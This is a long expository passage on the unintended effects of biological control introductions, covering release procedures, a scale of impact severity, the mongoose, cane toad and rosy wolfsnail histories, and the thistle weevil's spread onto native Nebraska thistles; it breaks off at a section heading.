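# Biological control introductions and their effects on non-target species

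## What biological control is and what counts as a non-target effect

Biological control is the use of living organisms to reduce the numbers of a pest or weed. The released organism, called the agent, is usually an insect, such as a beetle that eats a weed, a ladybird that eats aphids, or a parasitoid, which is a wasp or fly whose young develop on or in another insect and kill it. The pest or weed is the target. Any effect of the agent on another species is a non-target effect, from minor feeding damage to the loss of a whole population.

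Classical biological control introduces a pest's natural enemy from another region, usually the pest's region of origin, to establish a permanent population. Most of the target pests are also non-native. Augmentative biological control repeatedly releases large numbers of a natural enemy for immediate control, without aiming to establish it permanently. A commercial industry breeds the animals for these releases. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, in *Exotic biological control agents*, count more than 230 invertebrate species sold for use against about 100 pests. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, put the area under augmentative control in Latin America at 62 million hectares in 2024.

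The two methods differ in whether the released animals are meant to establish permanently, and the number released is a poor guide to that. A US government facility has reared more than 9 million parasitoid wasps since 2009 against the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that kills ash trees, and *Emerald Ash Borer Biological Control Release and Recovery Guidelines* (Dodge, Booth and colleagues, 2026) reports releases in 34 of the 37 infested states. This is still classical control, because the wasps are meant to stay. Conversely, some augmentative agents have escaped from greenhouses and established outdoors, though nobody intended them to.

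### One release, from search to spread

The weevil *Rhinoncomimus latipes*, a black beetle about 2 millimetres long, went through the usual stages of a classical release. Its target is mile-a-minute weed, an Asian vine that reached Pennsylvania on nursery stock in the 1930s. The vine's stems grow up to 6 metres long and climb over other plants, blocking their light. A 1994 federal assessment found that eradication was no longer feasible because the weed grew in at least seven states and birds and water were spreading its seeds. *Field Release of Rhinoncomimus latipes* (2004), by the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), describes what followed.

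Researchers searched in China, where the weevil did considerable damage to the vine and appeared to live on nothing else. Its larvae bore into the stem, and a single larva kills the growing tip, which then sets no seed. The researchers also tried a Chinese moth, *Timandra griseata*, but rejected it because it developed on buckwheat and accepted that crop as readily as the weed.

The weevils went next to a quarantine laboratory in Delaware. At this stage staff learn to rear the insect, rid the colony of its own parasites and diseases, and identify the species. Identification is easy to get wrong. A Chinese specialist in the wider weevil family first gave the insect another name, and a Russian authority on its subfamily corrected him. Identity matters because test results hold only for the animals tested. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed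 Biocontrol?*, describe a moth that New Zealand released against gorse after tests on one source population. The released insects were a mixture of two populations with different diets.

The host-specificity tests came next. These tests offer the agent other species to see which it accepts and can develop on. Adult weevils confined for 30 days with only relatives of mile-a-minute weed to eat fed a little on several of them, and on some, up to 80 percent of the weevils survived. When the weed was also in the cage, they did not eat the relatives. Females laid an average of 49 eggs each on the weed and none on any other plant, and no larvae placed on other plants survived.

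These results concern the fundamental host range, the set of species that an agent can use in a cage. The realised host range is the set that it does use in the field. The two can differ. A plant that the agent uses in a cage may never be harmed in the field, and a poor host may become important where the preferred one is missing. USDA APHIS acknowledged that laboratory tests predict the fundamental range accurately but the realised range less reliably.

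Permission took about seven months from the first favourable opinion. On 30 December 2003, a technical advisory group that included members from the wildlife, park, forest and land agencies recommended release. The Fish and Wildlife Service agreed on 9 April 2004 that harm to threatened species was unlikely. The only federally endangered plant in the weed's genus grew in a dry part of California, far from the wet ground that the vine prefers. APHIS could refuse the permit or attach conditions to it, but its final assessment, in July 2004, proposed no conditions. One of the two people who prepared that assessment was the University of Delaware entomologist who had led the petition for release.

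The international standard for such decisions is the *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017) of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests. It is based largely on the premise that an agent may itself be a pest. Under the standard, authorities should analyse that risk before import or release and encourage monitoring afterwards. IPPC's *Revision of ISPM 3* (2026), a draft plan for replacing the standard, describes it as out of date. The new version is to specify what importers must document about an agent's establishment potential, host specificity, spread, and direct and indirect impacts.

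Once a permit is granted, practitioners release the agent, often in modest numbers because the founders are expected to breed. In Hawaii, staff released 13,379 parasitic wasps at 162 sites against the nettle caterpillar, an average of about 83 a site, and *Aroplectrus dimerus (Hymenoptera: Eulophidae), Ectoparasitoid of the Nettle Caterpillar* reports that the wasp established throughout the islands. An agent is established when it maintains itself without further releases, which people have to check in the field. Staff at sites in the ash borer programme commit to two years of releases and then two years of searching traps and bark for the wasps' descendants.

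Many agents fail to establish or to control their pest. Van Lenteren and Bueno examined 387 insect species, listed in a global database of introductions, that countries in Latin America and the Caribbean imported for classical control. They found that 128 established, and 57 of those significantly reduced their pest.

### Why success is cheap and mistakes last

An agent that does establish keeps working at almost no cost because it reproduces on its own, finds new patches of the pest, and increases when the pest does. The same traits take it out of human control. For the weevil, USDA APHIS reasoned that release at even one site amounted to release across the whole area with suitable plants and climate, and that the effects of a shift to new hosts "may not be easily reversed." Van Lenteren and Bueno made the stronger claim that a harmful agent is difficult or impossible to eradicate once established.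 A grower can usually end augmentative releases by no longer buying the insects, but there is no equivalent way to stop a classical agent that has established.

The breadth of an agent's diet is therefore the central question before release. A specialist uses one or a few related species, while a generalist uses many. Generalists are useful because they can live on other prey while the pest is scarce and are already present when it returns, but the non-target harm falls on that other prey. A specialist tends to decline along with its target, so an effective one limits its own numbers. But a specialist that breeds well without suppressing its target stays abundant and can affect other species even if it doesn't eat them.

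### Direct and indirect effects

In a direct effect, the agent itself acts on the non-target species, typically by eating it or laying eggs in it. An indirect effect happens through a third species. For example, a local predator may feed on the agent, become more numerous, and eat more of another species. Suckling and Sforza cite gall flies, released against knapweed in North America, that increased the number of native deer mice.

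The target's decline can also cause indirect effects. When a leaf beetle cleared St John's wort from American rangeland, other weeds sometimes replaced it. Beetles released against saltcedar, an invasive shrub, stripped the leaves from shrubs in which the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests, and the United States halted movement of the beetles between states. Suckling and Sforza treated the harm to the bird as hypothetical because they found no reports that defoliation had caused nests to fail. Host-specificity tests would not reveal either problem, because in both cases the agent eats only its target.

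### How large an effect is

The term "non-target effect" covers such a wide range of effects that it is of little use without a measure of their size. Suckling and Sforza adapted a five-step scale from New Zealand's regulation of new organisms and applied it to biological control agents used against weeds.

| Step | Individual plants | Plant population | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding; little successful development of the agent | No effect | No effect |
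| Minor | Feeding damage | Seasonal feeding on fewer than half of the plants, which recover | No effect |
| Moderate | Reduced fitness | Agent sustains itself on the plant; reproduction suffers across the population | Slight harm to habitat, or harm to other control agents |
| Major | Deaths and reduced reproduction | Readily detectable impact | Detectable change in habitat and in other organisms |
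| Massive | Death before reproduction | Rapid decline or loss of the species | Change in the habitat structure of keystone species, on which many others depend |

The major step of the scale also includes minor effects on ecosystem processes, and the massive step includes disruption of the ecosystem and of plant succession, the sequence in which plant communities replace one another.

Suckling and Sforza's example of a minimal effect is a moth released against gorse that shows limited development on a related weed. Their minor example is the St John's wort beetle, which damages a native Californian relative of its target, though the relative remains common. Their moderate example is a weevil on the native tall thistle, though they conceded that this rating may be too high. The major example is the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* on Platte thistle, and the massive one is the cactus moth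 on a rare cactus in Florida, though they called that rating potential.

They count only moderate effects and above as significant, because they define moderate effects as the level at which plant populations begin to decline. Weaker attack has no population-level effect, meaning that it doesn't change the numbers or growth of the whole population. Whether attack reduces a population depends partly on how many seeds the plants produce relative to the room for seedlings. Suppose that a stand of thistles drops 10,000 sound seeds on ground with room for 100 seedlings. An insect that eats half of the seeds leaves 5,000 for those 100 places, and the next stand may be as large as the last. If the stand instead drops 100 seeds on ground with plenty of room, losing half of them could halve the new generation.

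Ecologists express the outcome as the population growth rate, λ, the factor by which a population multiplies each year or generation. A population shrinks when λ is below 1. A loss that lowers λ from 1.3 to 1.1 leaves a growing population, whereas a smaller loss that lowers it from 1.05 to 0.95 a year will, if it persists, leave about 36 percent of the plants after 20 years. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the amount of visible damage alone whether a species is declining. Writing about insects, Hajek and colleagues likewise note that occasional feeding on a native species does not imply a population effect, and that researchers have seldom done the work needed to find out.

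The scale has no place for slight indirect effects, because it classes all indirect effects as at least moderate. It also requires population data that most programmes never collected. Suckling and Sforza thought that people would probably have noticed moderate or larger effects even without such data. That seems reasonable for a large cactus in a well-visited region but less plausible for an obscure moth, though their review covered only plants.

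### From confidence to caution

Planters and governments released animals against pests long before biological control was a science. They introduced the cane toad to Caribbean islands around 1830, insects against prickly pear to India in 1863, and the mongoose to Jamaica in 1872. The method's reputation dates from 1888 and 1889, when an Australian ladybird brought the cottony cushion scale under control in California. Synthetic insecticides overshadowed biological control after the Second World War, but concern about their effects, heightened by Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962, revived interest. According to Hajek and colleagues, introductions of insects against insect pests peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s. Many practitioners had regarded a broad diet as an advantage in a control agent. In 1983 Howarth, a systematist in Hawaii, asked whether classical control was a panacea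 or a Pandora's box, and by the early 1990s risk had become the main subject of debate. Governments adopted the first international code of conduct in 1995, and the number of introductions fell.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the evidence on early releases consists of case histories pieced together from old reports and later surveys. These can establish that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it came about, but they can't show how often such harm happens, because people mostly write histories of notorious releases. A long-term field study, which counts the same non-target population year after year, can show whether numbers fell after the agent arrived, although drought or grazing may cause the same decline.

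Experiments can separate these causes. Researchers use cages or insecticide to keep the agent off some plants, leave others exposed, and compare survival and seed production, usually on small plots for a few seasons. They can study larger areas by comparing regions, although the regions may also differ in other ways. These comparisons can show whether a native species fares worse where the agent is present, or whether attack continues where the target is absent.

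Evaluations of successful programmes measure how far the pest declined and what the decline was worth, which matters because leaving a pest alone or spraying it also harms other species. The only evidence of how often agents cause harm comes from worldwide counts, which compare the number of agents with recorded damage to the number released. Those counts depend on how thoroughly people looked for damage, and van Lenteren and Bueno note that until about 50 years ago programmes usually did not monitor for negative effects. Laboratory tests are the main evidence a regulator can have about a new agent before its release. They show which species the agent can eat and breed on, but not how much it will eat in the field or whether any population will shrink as a result.

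## Case histories of released predators: mongoose, cane toad and rosy wolfsnail

The most notorious releases in biological control involved generalist predators: the small Indian mongoose, the cane toad and the rosy wolfsnail, a snail that eats other snails. Messing and Wright (2006), in *Biological Control of Invasive Species*, attribute the most serious and best-documented damage in Hawaii and elsewhere to predatory vertebrates and snails. People released all three animals with little or no study of their effects on native species. The evidence linking the damage to the predator varies in strength from case to case, and the evidence on whether the pest declined also varies.

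### The small Indian mongoose

In February 1872, the planter William Bancroft Espeut imported nine mongooses from India to Jamaica, where rats were eating the sugar cane on estates. Mongooses had a reputation in India for killing rats and snakes, and nobody seriously analyzed what else they might eat. They bred quickly, and planters on other Caribbean islands soon acquired the offspring. In 1883, a small group of farmers took mongooses to Hawaii. According to Messing and Wright, Hawaii had no rules on such imports until 1890.

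Mongooses killed rats, and Van Lenteren and Bueno conclude that they reduced black rat populations in cane, though other ecologists see little sign that pest control improved in Hawaii. It is hard to say how large or lasting the benefit was, because early reports came from planters, who estimated their savings rather than counting rats. Mongooses hunt on the ground by day, whereas black rats are active at night and often nest in trees, so many rats stay out of reach. Mongooses also damaged crops.

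The mongoose eats amphibians, reptiles and ground-nesting birds. Naturalists have blamed it for the loss of several Jamaican animals, including a petrel that nested in burrows and a large lizard, the giant galliwasp. These claims are weak where the only evidence is that a species disappeared after the mongoose arrived in 1872. By then black rats had been eating eggs on Jamaica for some three centuries, cats and dogs ran wild, and planters had cleared much of the lowland forest, so a species could already have been nearly extinct. Reports of extinction can also be wrong. By the 1940s naturalists believed the Jamaican iguana was extinct, but a pig hunter found one alive in 1990.

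Comparisons between islands give better evidence, because rats live on nearly all the larger islands but mongooses live on only some of them. The St Croix ground lizard disappeared from the main island of St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, but survived on small islets that mongooses had not reached. In Hawaii, mongooses never became established on Kauai, and the nene, a native ground-nesting goose, does better there than on the islands with mongooses. Both differences could have other causes. The islets have fewer people, farms and dogs than St Croix, and Kauai may offer geese better feeding.

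Removing a predator is a stronger test of its effect on native species than observing declines after its release. In 1979 people released about 30 mongooses on the Japanese island of Amami Oshima to control the habu, a venomous snake. The habu is active mainly at night, and the mongooses, which hunt by day, ate other native animals, including the endangered Amami rabbit. When trapping reduced mongoose numbers, the rabbits and several native frogs increased. In September 2024 the Japanese government declared the mongoose eradicated there. Trapping can therefore sometimes eradicate an established predator, although it took more than two decades on this one island.

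Mongooses maintain the rabies virus on several Caribbean islands, including Cuba, Puerto Rico and Grenada, and can pass it to dogs, livestock and people. Rats and forest clearance cannot explain this harm, and a trial of the mongoose's diet would not have revealed the risk. Hawaii has mongooses but no rabies, so the harm also depends on the virus reaching the island.

### The cane toad in Queensland

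In Queensland the pests were beetles whose grubs eat sugar cane roots. Reg Mungomery, a Queensland government entomologist, brought cane toads from Hawaii in 1935, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*. EBSCO's *Cane Toads in Australia* reports that he caught 102 toads, had more than 2,000 within two months of breeding them at an experimental farm, and released 2,400 in and around the town of Gordonvale in mid-August.

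Several scientists objected that nobody had studied whether the toads would control Australian cane beetles or what they would do to other species. One of them, the entomologist Walter Froggatt, warned that the toads would spread west without limit. The federal government banned further releases in December 1935. Sugar growers and the state's sugar research bureau lobbied against the ban, and the government lifted it in September 1936. The Conversation's *The toad we love to hate* reports that people then released toads as far away as Mackay and Bundaberg, and that toads now occupy more than 1.4 million square kilometres.

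Nobody had evaluated the cane toads' effect on their original targets until 85 years after the release, when *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown 2020) reported that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads were introduced. One common explanation for the failure is that toads and beetles seldom meet, because the grubs live underground and adult greyback beetles, one of the main pests, fly up into trees to feed.

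Shine and colleagues proposed that indirect effects also mattered. The toads ate pest insects, but they also ate ants that prey on the beetles. They poisoned monitor lizards, another natural enemy of the beetles. Crop-eating rodents, which can eat toads without ill effect, may have become more abundant. On this account, any direct benefit to growers was probably smaller than the loss through these other species.

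Production did not rise, which is good evidence against a large benefit but doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Sugar production also depends on weather, planted area and cane variety, so a small benefit in some districts could have gone unnoticed. Growers now control the beetles with insecticides.

The cane toad has a better record against pests in the Caribbean than in Australia. Van Lenteren and Bueno conclude that the toads brought to several islands around 1830 helped control insects in sugar cane, although they also caused harm. A century later, advocates promoted the toad as a success in Puerto Rico. BlueSci's *Something to declare* suggests that differences between the ecosystems could explain the contrast.

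The Caribbean evidence is also limited, because van Lenteren and Bueno lacked the original experimental data for most of the species they classified and relied on secondary accounts. Their verdict therefore supports the claim that toads helped in some places better than any estimate of how much. The people who took toads to Queensland still had some grounds for optimism, but they wrongly assumed, without running a trial, that results against one set of insects would carry over to different beetles in a different country.

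### How the toad kills predators, and which populations recovered

Cane toads did much of their damage in Australia by poisoning predators that tried to eat them, a danger that tests of the toad's own diet would have missed. Glands behind a toad's head release poisons called bufodienolides, which act on the heart. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with toads of this family and die within minutes of trying to eat one. The poisoned crocodiles they found alive had seizures, paralysed limbs or bouts of rolling underwater, and the researchers could not save any of them.

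The first survey of the cane toad's impact on Australian animals appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release. By then, researchers had little chance of getting a proper baseline for the areas that toads had occupied longest. Further west, they could still count predators before the toads arrived.

Several studies of this kind followed the yellow-spotted monitor, a tropical lizard up to 2 metres long, and recorded declines of more than 90 percent after toads arrived. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) examined whether such populations recover by comparing 45 sites, some without toads and others that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The researchers counted yellow-spotted monitors at 24 sites across the tropics and lace monitors, a larger species, at 21 sites along the east coast. At each site, one observer searched on foot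 and by vehicle for five days, and eight baited cameras recorded visiting animals.

Counts of yellow-spotted monitors were far lower at sites toads had invaded, and most of the sites with the longest exposure showed no recovery. Lace monitor numbers did not change significantly when toads arrived. They were lower at sites that toads had occupied for an intermediate time, but Pettit and colleagues found this puzzling and doubted that toads were the cause.

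The difference between the two lizards may come partly from what else they can eat. Pettit and colleagues recorded an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey on the east coast but 0.14 in the tropics, where cats, farming and altered fire regimes have probably reduced them. In the dry season, yellow-spotted monitors also hunt beside shrinking pools, where toads gather. The monitors remain common at a few invaded sites with plentiful other food, such as a fish farm, turtle-nesting beaches and a wetland full of snakes.

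Yellow-spotted monitors were still abundant at north-western sites that toads had not reached, even though the survey found few small mammals there. A shortage of mammals alone therefore doesn't seem to remove the lizards, although it may make the toads' effect worse or slow the recovery. The study is also limited because most of its evidence comes from comparing places rather than following each population over time. The researchers chose sites with records of the lizards, and if those records were recent, the study would have missed places where the lizards had already vanished and understated the loss.

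Monitors that live alongside toads generally refuse to eat them. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that, in food trials at 41 sites, monitors refused toads both soon after the invasion and 80 years later. Pettit and colleagues suggest that the more cautious young lace monitors may survive better and quickly replace those that toads kill.

The northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, suffered a similar collapse. Quolls disappeared from monitored sites in Kakadu National Park within about a year of the toads' arrival in the early 2000s. They had already been retreating from parts of northern Australia, so toads cannot account for the species' whole decline. In 2003 conservation staff moved 64 quolls to two islands without toads, where their descendants increased into the thousands. The islands also had no cats or dingoes, so the increase cannot be attributed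 to the absence of toads alone.

Freshwater crocodiles declined by 65 to 77 percent on some rivers after cane toads arrived. Other populations showed no short-term change, especially those that seldom hunt on land. Survey timing can also affect the result. On the Daly River, daytime surveys early in the dry season found no effect, while night surveys later in the season found a 64 percent decline. Ward-Fear and colleagues think the daytime observers missed the loss because toads kill mainly small crocodiles, which are less active or less visible by day.

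Natural fluctuations in frog numbers can easily look like harm caused by cane toads. *Frogs in the spotlight* reports monthly counts of native frogs at Fogg Dam, in the Northern Territory, from 1999, six years before the toads arrived, until nine years after. Two of the four common species almost vanished from the counts for 20 months between 2011 and 2013, then returned, while two others stayed at normal levels. If the counts had ended in 2012, people might have blamed the toads for wiping out two species.

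Smaller predators can increase when monitors no longer eat them, an effect ecologists call mesopredator release. Pettit and colleagues suggest that they may then reduce the prey left for the surviving monitors. Some native animals can eat toads without harm. BlueSci describes crows and kites that turn toads onto their backs to avoid the glands, and native water rats that cut out the edible parts and discard the poisonous organs.

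### Attempts to limit the toad's damage

Nobody has found a way to eradicate cane toads from mainland Australia, so researchers have recently tried to change how predators respond to them. One method, taste-aversion training, relies on the fact that animals tend to avoid a food that has made them sick. Ward-Fear and colleagues tested it on wild freshwater crocodiles in the Kimberley region of north-western Australia as the toads spread through the area.

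The toad baits were carcasses with the head, poison glands and internal organs removed, injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The trials used 2,395 baits along rivers in four gorge systems. Each trial ran for five nights in the late dry season, when crocodiles crowd into isolated pools. The crocodiles took 92 percent of the toad baits on the first night and about half by the fifth.

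A full crocodile might also ignore baits, so the researchers offered chicken on the first and last nights. The contrast was clearest at Scrooten, a single isolated pool crowded with crocodiles. Crocodiles there took 96 percent of the toad baits and 92 percent of the chicken on the first night. On the last night they took 26 percent of the toad baits and 76 percent of the chicken.

The best evidence on survival comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where rangers who run boat tours had recorded dead crocodiles since before the invasion. The comparison site, Roundwater, was a group of pools 5 kilometres downstream where nobody put out baits. The percentages in the table are deaths as a share of the estimated local population.

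| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu, with baiting in 2021 | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater, without baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (0.5%) | No count |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No count |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, including 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report an immediate 95 percent drop in deaths. That figure seems to compare the three deaths after baiting in 2021 with the 63 in all of 2020. Crocodile deaths occur from July to November, and the trials took place in September and October, so only the end of the 2021 season came after baiting. Twelve crocodiles died that year, nine of them before the trial ended, so deaths may have begun to fall before the baits could have had much effect.

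The 2022 total, which is a fairer comparison, was a third of the 2020 total, while the death rate at Roundwater rose. This still suggests that the baits helped, but the only comparison site held about 22 crocodiles. The researchers found no deaths at the other baited sites after the trials, but those sites had no unbaited site nearby for comparison. They also did not directly test whether crocodiles that avoided the salted baits would avoid live toads.

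Researchers have trained monitor lizards to avoid toads by using small live ones, which carry less poison than adults. NESP Landscapes (2016), an Australian research hub, quotes Georgia Ward-Fear, the lead researcher on the first field trial, as saying that half of the trained lizards had avoided toads by the end of the 18-month study, whereas almost all the untrained ones died within four months of the toads' arrival. However, Conservation Evidence, which summarises trials for conservation managers, notes that training improved survival at only one of the two sites.

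Ward-Fear (2016) compared two ways of training lizards to avoid cane toads and found that live young toads protected lizards in the wild better than sausages made from toad meat. Later work extended the live-toad method to whole populations by releasing toad eggs, tadpoles or very young toads ahead of the main invasion. *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads* (Molloy, 2024) describes this work at Macquarie University. The method adds more toads to the environment, but only in places that adult toads are about to reach anyway.

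Another project aims to stop the toads before they reach the Pilbara, a dry region of Western Australia. A study led by Curtin University predicted that toads would arrive there by 2041 and could occupy three quarters of the region, threatening 25 native species (Charles Darwin University, *Eradication would cost billions*, 2026). South of Broome, the only water toads can reach in the dry season is in ranchers' cattle dams and troughs. If ranchers replace open dams with tanks and troughs that toads cannot enter, the toads should be unable to reach the Pilbara.

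Western Australia's waterless barrier against cane toads received its final funding and approval in November 2026, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026). Rio Tinto and its partners are contributing 28 million Australian dollars over five years, according to finanzen.at's *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads* (2026). The plan is to modify or contain 685 pieces of water equipment on six cattle stations, across 7,500 square kilometres, starting in 2027. UA.News' *Western Australia to create waterless barrier against cane toads* reports that the nearest toads are about 100 kilometres from Broome and that construction will take two to five years. Modified water points have kept toads out elsewhere, but a barrier of this size must also work in unusually wet years and stop toads that travel on vehicles.

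### The rosy wolfsnail and the tree snails of Moorea

The rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, comes from the south-eastern United States. It eats other snails, which it tracks by their slime trails, and it can climb trees. Hawaiian agricultural officials introduced it in 1955 to control the giant African snail, a large crop pest that people had carried across the Pacific. After the African snail reached French Polynesia, agricultural officials there released the wolfsnail on Tahiti in 1974 and on the neighbouring island of Moorea in 1977.

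There is no convincing evidence that the wolfsnail controlled the African snail. Numbers of African snails fell on some islands after the release, but they also fell on islands without the predator, possibly because of disease. The wolfsnail prefers prey smaller than an adult African snail, and Pacific islands had many small native snails with no defence against such a predator.

Moorea had seven species of *Partula*, a genus of tree snails about 2 centimetres long. They produce few young and mature slowly, so they could not replace heavy losses. The wolfsnail spread across the island at roughly 1.2 kilometres a year, and the tree snails disappeared from each valley soon after it arrived. By 1987 searchers found no living *Partula* on Moorea, though later searches found small remnants of one of the seven species.

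The loss of *Partula* snails on Moorea is among the best-supported cases of extinction caused by a biological control agent because biologists had an unusually good baseline. Researchers had mapped the snails there since the early twentieth century to study how species form. The geneticists Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson were still working on these populations when the rosy wolfsnail arrived, and they knew which valleys held which snails. They could therefore see that *Partula* disappeared as the predator advanced but remained in places it had not yet reached.

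Other explanations for the loss of the tree snails fit the evidence poorly. Forest clearance would not have followed the same path as the wolfsnail's spread, and the tree snails vanished from valleys where the forest was still standing. Rats had lived alongside them on the island for centuries. The wolfsnail readily eats *Partula*, so the mechanism is clear, and similar losses followed its release on other islands in the group.

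The wolfsnail clearly contributed to the decline of Hawaii's native tree snails, but its share of the loss is harder to separate from other causes than on Moorea. Messing and Wright report that it had a strong impact on the snails, and other ecologists blame it for several extinctions. The snails had also lost much of their forest, rats ate them, and collectors had taken large numbers of their colourful shells.

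Biologists took some Moorean snails into captivity before the wild populations disappeared, and zoos have bred them since. An early attempt to reintroduce them, in the 1990s, used a fenced reserve on Moorea. The snails reproduced there, but wolfsnails got in when the barriers failed. Since 2015, zoos and the French Polynesian government have released thousands of captive-bred snails directly into the forest on several islands.

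In 2024 field workers on Moorea found adult *Partula tohiveana* without the paint marks that zoo staff put on released snails, so these adults must have been born in the wild. The International Union for Conservation of Nature then moved the species from Extinct in the Wild to Critically Endangered. The recovery is fragile because wolfsnails remain on the island. On some Pacific islands, native snails are also threatened by a predatory flatworm from New Guinea, which people have also introduced to control the African snail.

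### What these histories can establish

The rosy wolfsnail's introduction to Moorea shows that a predator can eliminate most of a group of native species within about ten years. The cane toad and the mongoose point to dangers other than predation, such as poison and disease. Even if similar cases are rare, regulators can use these to decide what to ask about a new agent.

Notorious cases like these are not evidence of how common such harm is, and the animals are unusual even among released predators. Van Lenteren and Bueno list 116 species of exotic predators for Latin America and the Caribbean. Only two, the mongoose and the cane toad, were vertebrates, and both arrived before biological control was a profession.

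Messing and Wright argue that such early introductions have unfairly damaged the reputation of later, regulated releases of insects. They had a stake in the question because they had been trying without success to get a permit for a parasitic wasp in Hawaii. But they are right that a mammal chosen by a group of farmers in 1883 is weak evidence about the risk from an insect that passed modern tests. Downie (2023), a zoologist, argues more broadly that people should remember the toad whenever anyone proposes introducing a foreign species to solve an ecological problem. The toad's history is a good reason to investigate each proposal, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next agent is to do harm.

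Poor records can make an introduction look less harmful or more harmful than it was. Some species may have disappeared before anyone described them, and losses may have gone unrecorded during the four decades when no one surveyed the cane toad's impact. But people can also blame an agent for losses that never happened. Messing and Wright cite critics who attributed the extinction of several Hawaiian moths to biological control, but later searches found abundant populations of some of those moths.

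Even an accurate history may be a poor guide to what happens next. Shine and Phillips, in *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, write that science failed to predict where toads would spread and what they would do. For example, the two monitor lizards are both large, eat a wide range of prey and can die from eating a toad, yet one species collapsed across much of its range and the other remained common.

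## Long-term field studies of the thistle weevil Rhinocyllus conicus

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil whose larvae destroy thistle seeds. Biological control practitioners released it in Canada in 1968 and in the United States in 1969 against musk thistle, *Carduus nutans*, a Eurasian weed of pastures and roadsides. It later spread to native thistles. In Nebraska, ecologists had been dissecting the flower heads of one of these native species for years before the weevil arrived, so they could track the attack from its first season.

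### What the assessors knew in the 1960s

Musk thistle spreads only by seed, so an insect that eats the seed was an obvious candidate for its control. Adult weevils gather on the first flower heads of spring and lay eggs on the outside, covering each with a cap of chewed plant tissue. The larvae hatch after about a week, bore into the base of the head and feed there for 25 to 40 days. The weevil has one generation a year.

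The entomologist Helmut Zwölfer tested the weevil in Europe during the 1960s. Host tests at the time focused on crops, which in the thistles' plant family include artichoke and safflower. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, report that the trials of adult feeding and egg-laying included one North American species, wavyleaf thistle. The adults only marginally accepted most thistles in the genus *Cirsium*, to which wavyleaf thistle belongs. In a small Canadian trial after the release, larvae on another native thistle died at 20 times the rate of larvae on musk thistle.

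Field records from Europe already showed that the weevil lived on several species of *Carduus* and *Cirsium* and on milk thistle. That should have been a warning, because North America has no native *Carduus* but about 100 native *Cirsium* species, according to Bugwood Wiki's *Carduus nutans*. The assessors knew the weevil could eat native thistles but expected little damage. They reasoned that weevils would choose musk thistle where they could, and that any using native thistles would leave fewer offspring. In 1984, Zwölfer and Harris still held that native thistles were unlikely to become a main host, though they conceded that it was hard to argue convincingly that these plants would escape damage.

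Field evidence soon supported both parts of that judgement. In Montana in the 1970s, an entomologist found weevil eggs on 98 to 99 percent of musk thistles and on 22 to 41 percent of the wavyleaf thistles growing with them. The weevil preferred musk thistle, but within a decade of its release it was also regularly laying eggs on the native wavyleaf thistle. Nobody had yet measured whether any native thistle was becoming rarer.

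### The weevil reaches the Nebraska prairies

Platte thistle, *Cirsium canescens*, grows sparsely on sandy prairie, mainly in the Sand Hills of Nebraska. A plant spends one or more years as a rosette of leaves, then flowers once and dies. It cannot spread by its roots, and its seeds do not survive in the soil from year to year, so each new generation depends on the latest seed crop.

Researchers began studying the insects in thistle flower heads at the Arapaho Prairie nature reserve in 1977 and at Niobrara Valley, a reserve 330 kilometres away, in 1990. Practitioners had released the weevil in Nebraska between 1969 and 1972, but researchers found none on these thistles in 16 years of observation. Louda (1998), in *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*, reports that immature weevils first appeared in dissected heads in 1993, at both reserves and on both Platte and wavyleaf thistle.

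The weevil then increased quickly on Platte thistle. Rose, Louda and Rees (2005), in *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*, fitted an equation to the number of weevil eggs on plants of different sizes in each year. For a plant 13 millimetres across at the root crown, about average for a flowering plant, the equation gives roughly 2 eggs in 1993, 16 in 1996 and 48 in 2000. In 1996 an infested head held about 5 viable seeds, compared with about 35 in a similar uninfested head, a loss of 86 percent. The population as a whole lost a smaller share of its seeds, because the weevils were concentrated on some of the plants. All the adults Louda saw at Arapaho that year were on 23 percent of the plants.

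Her team also tagged and recounted every Platte thistle in five plots at Arapaho, each covering 144 square metres. Between 1991 and 2002 the total ranged from 56 to 529 plants. It fell consistently after 1993, and only one plant flowered in 1999.

This evidence is strong because it includes years of data from before 1993. A survey begun in 2000 would have found sparse thistles full of weevils, with no way to tell whether the thistles had always been sparse. Louda and Potvin had also shown in an earlier experiment that native insects cut the thistle's seed by about 60 percent and that a shortage of seed limited the number of plants. Louda could therefore predict in 1998 that losing more seed would make the thistle scarcer. Cattle grazed only one of the two reserves, but the weevil increased on both, so grazing cannot explain its spread. However, the plant counts come from one prairie, with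 no weevil-free prairie for comparison, and a run of bad years could have contributed to the thistle's decline.

The weevil also affected a native picture-wing fly, *Paracantha culta*, whose larvae develop in the same flower heads. Louda reports that fly densities fell where weevils were dense. The weevil larvae may use up the food first, which would make the effect indirect. The observation is only a correlation, but in New Zealand, where practitioners released both this weevil and a gall fly against musk thistle, flower heads with the weevil held 46 to 93 percent fewer gall flies.

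### Two decades without a sign

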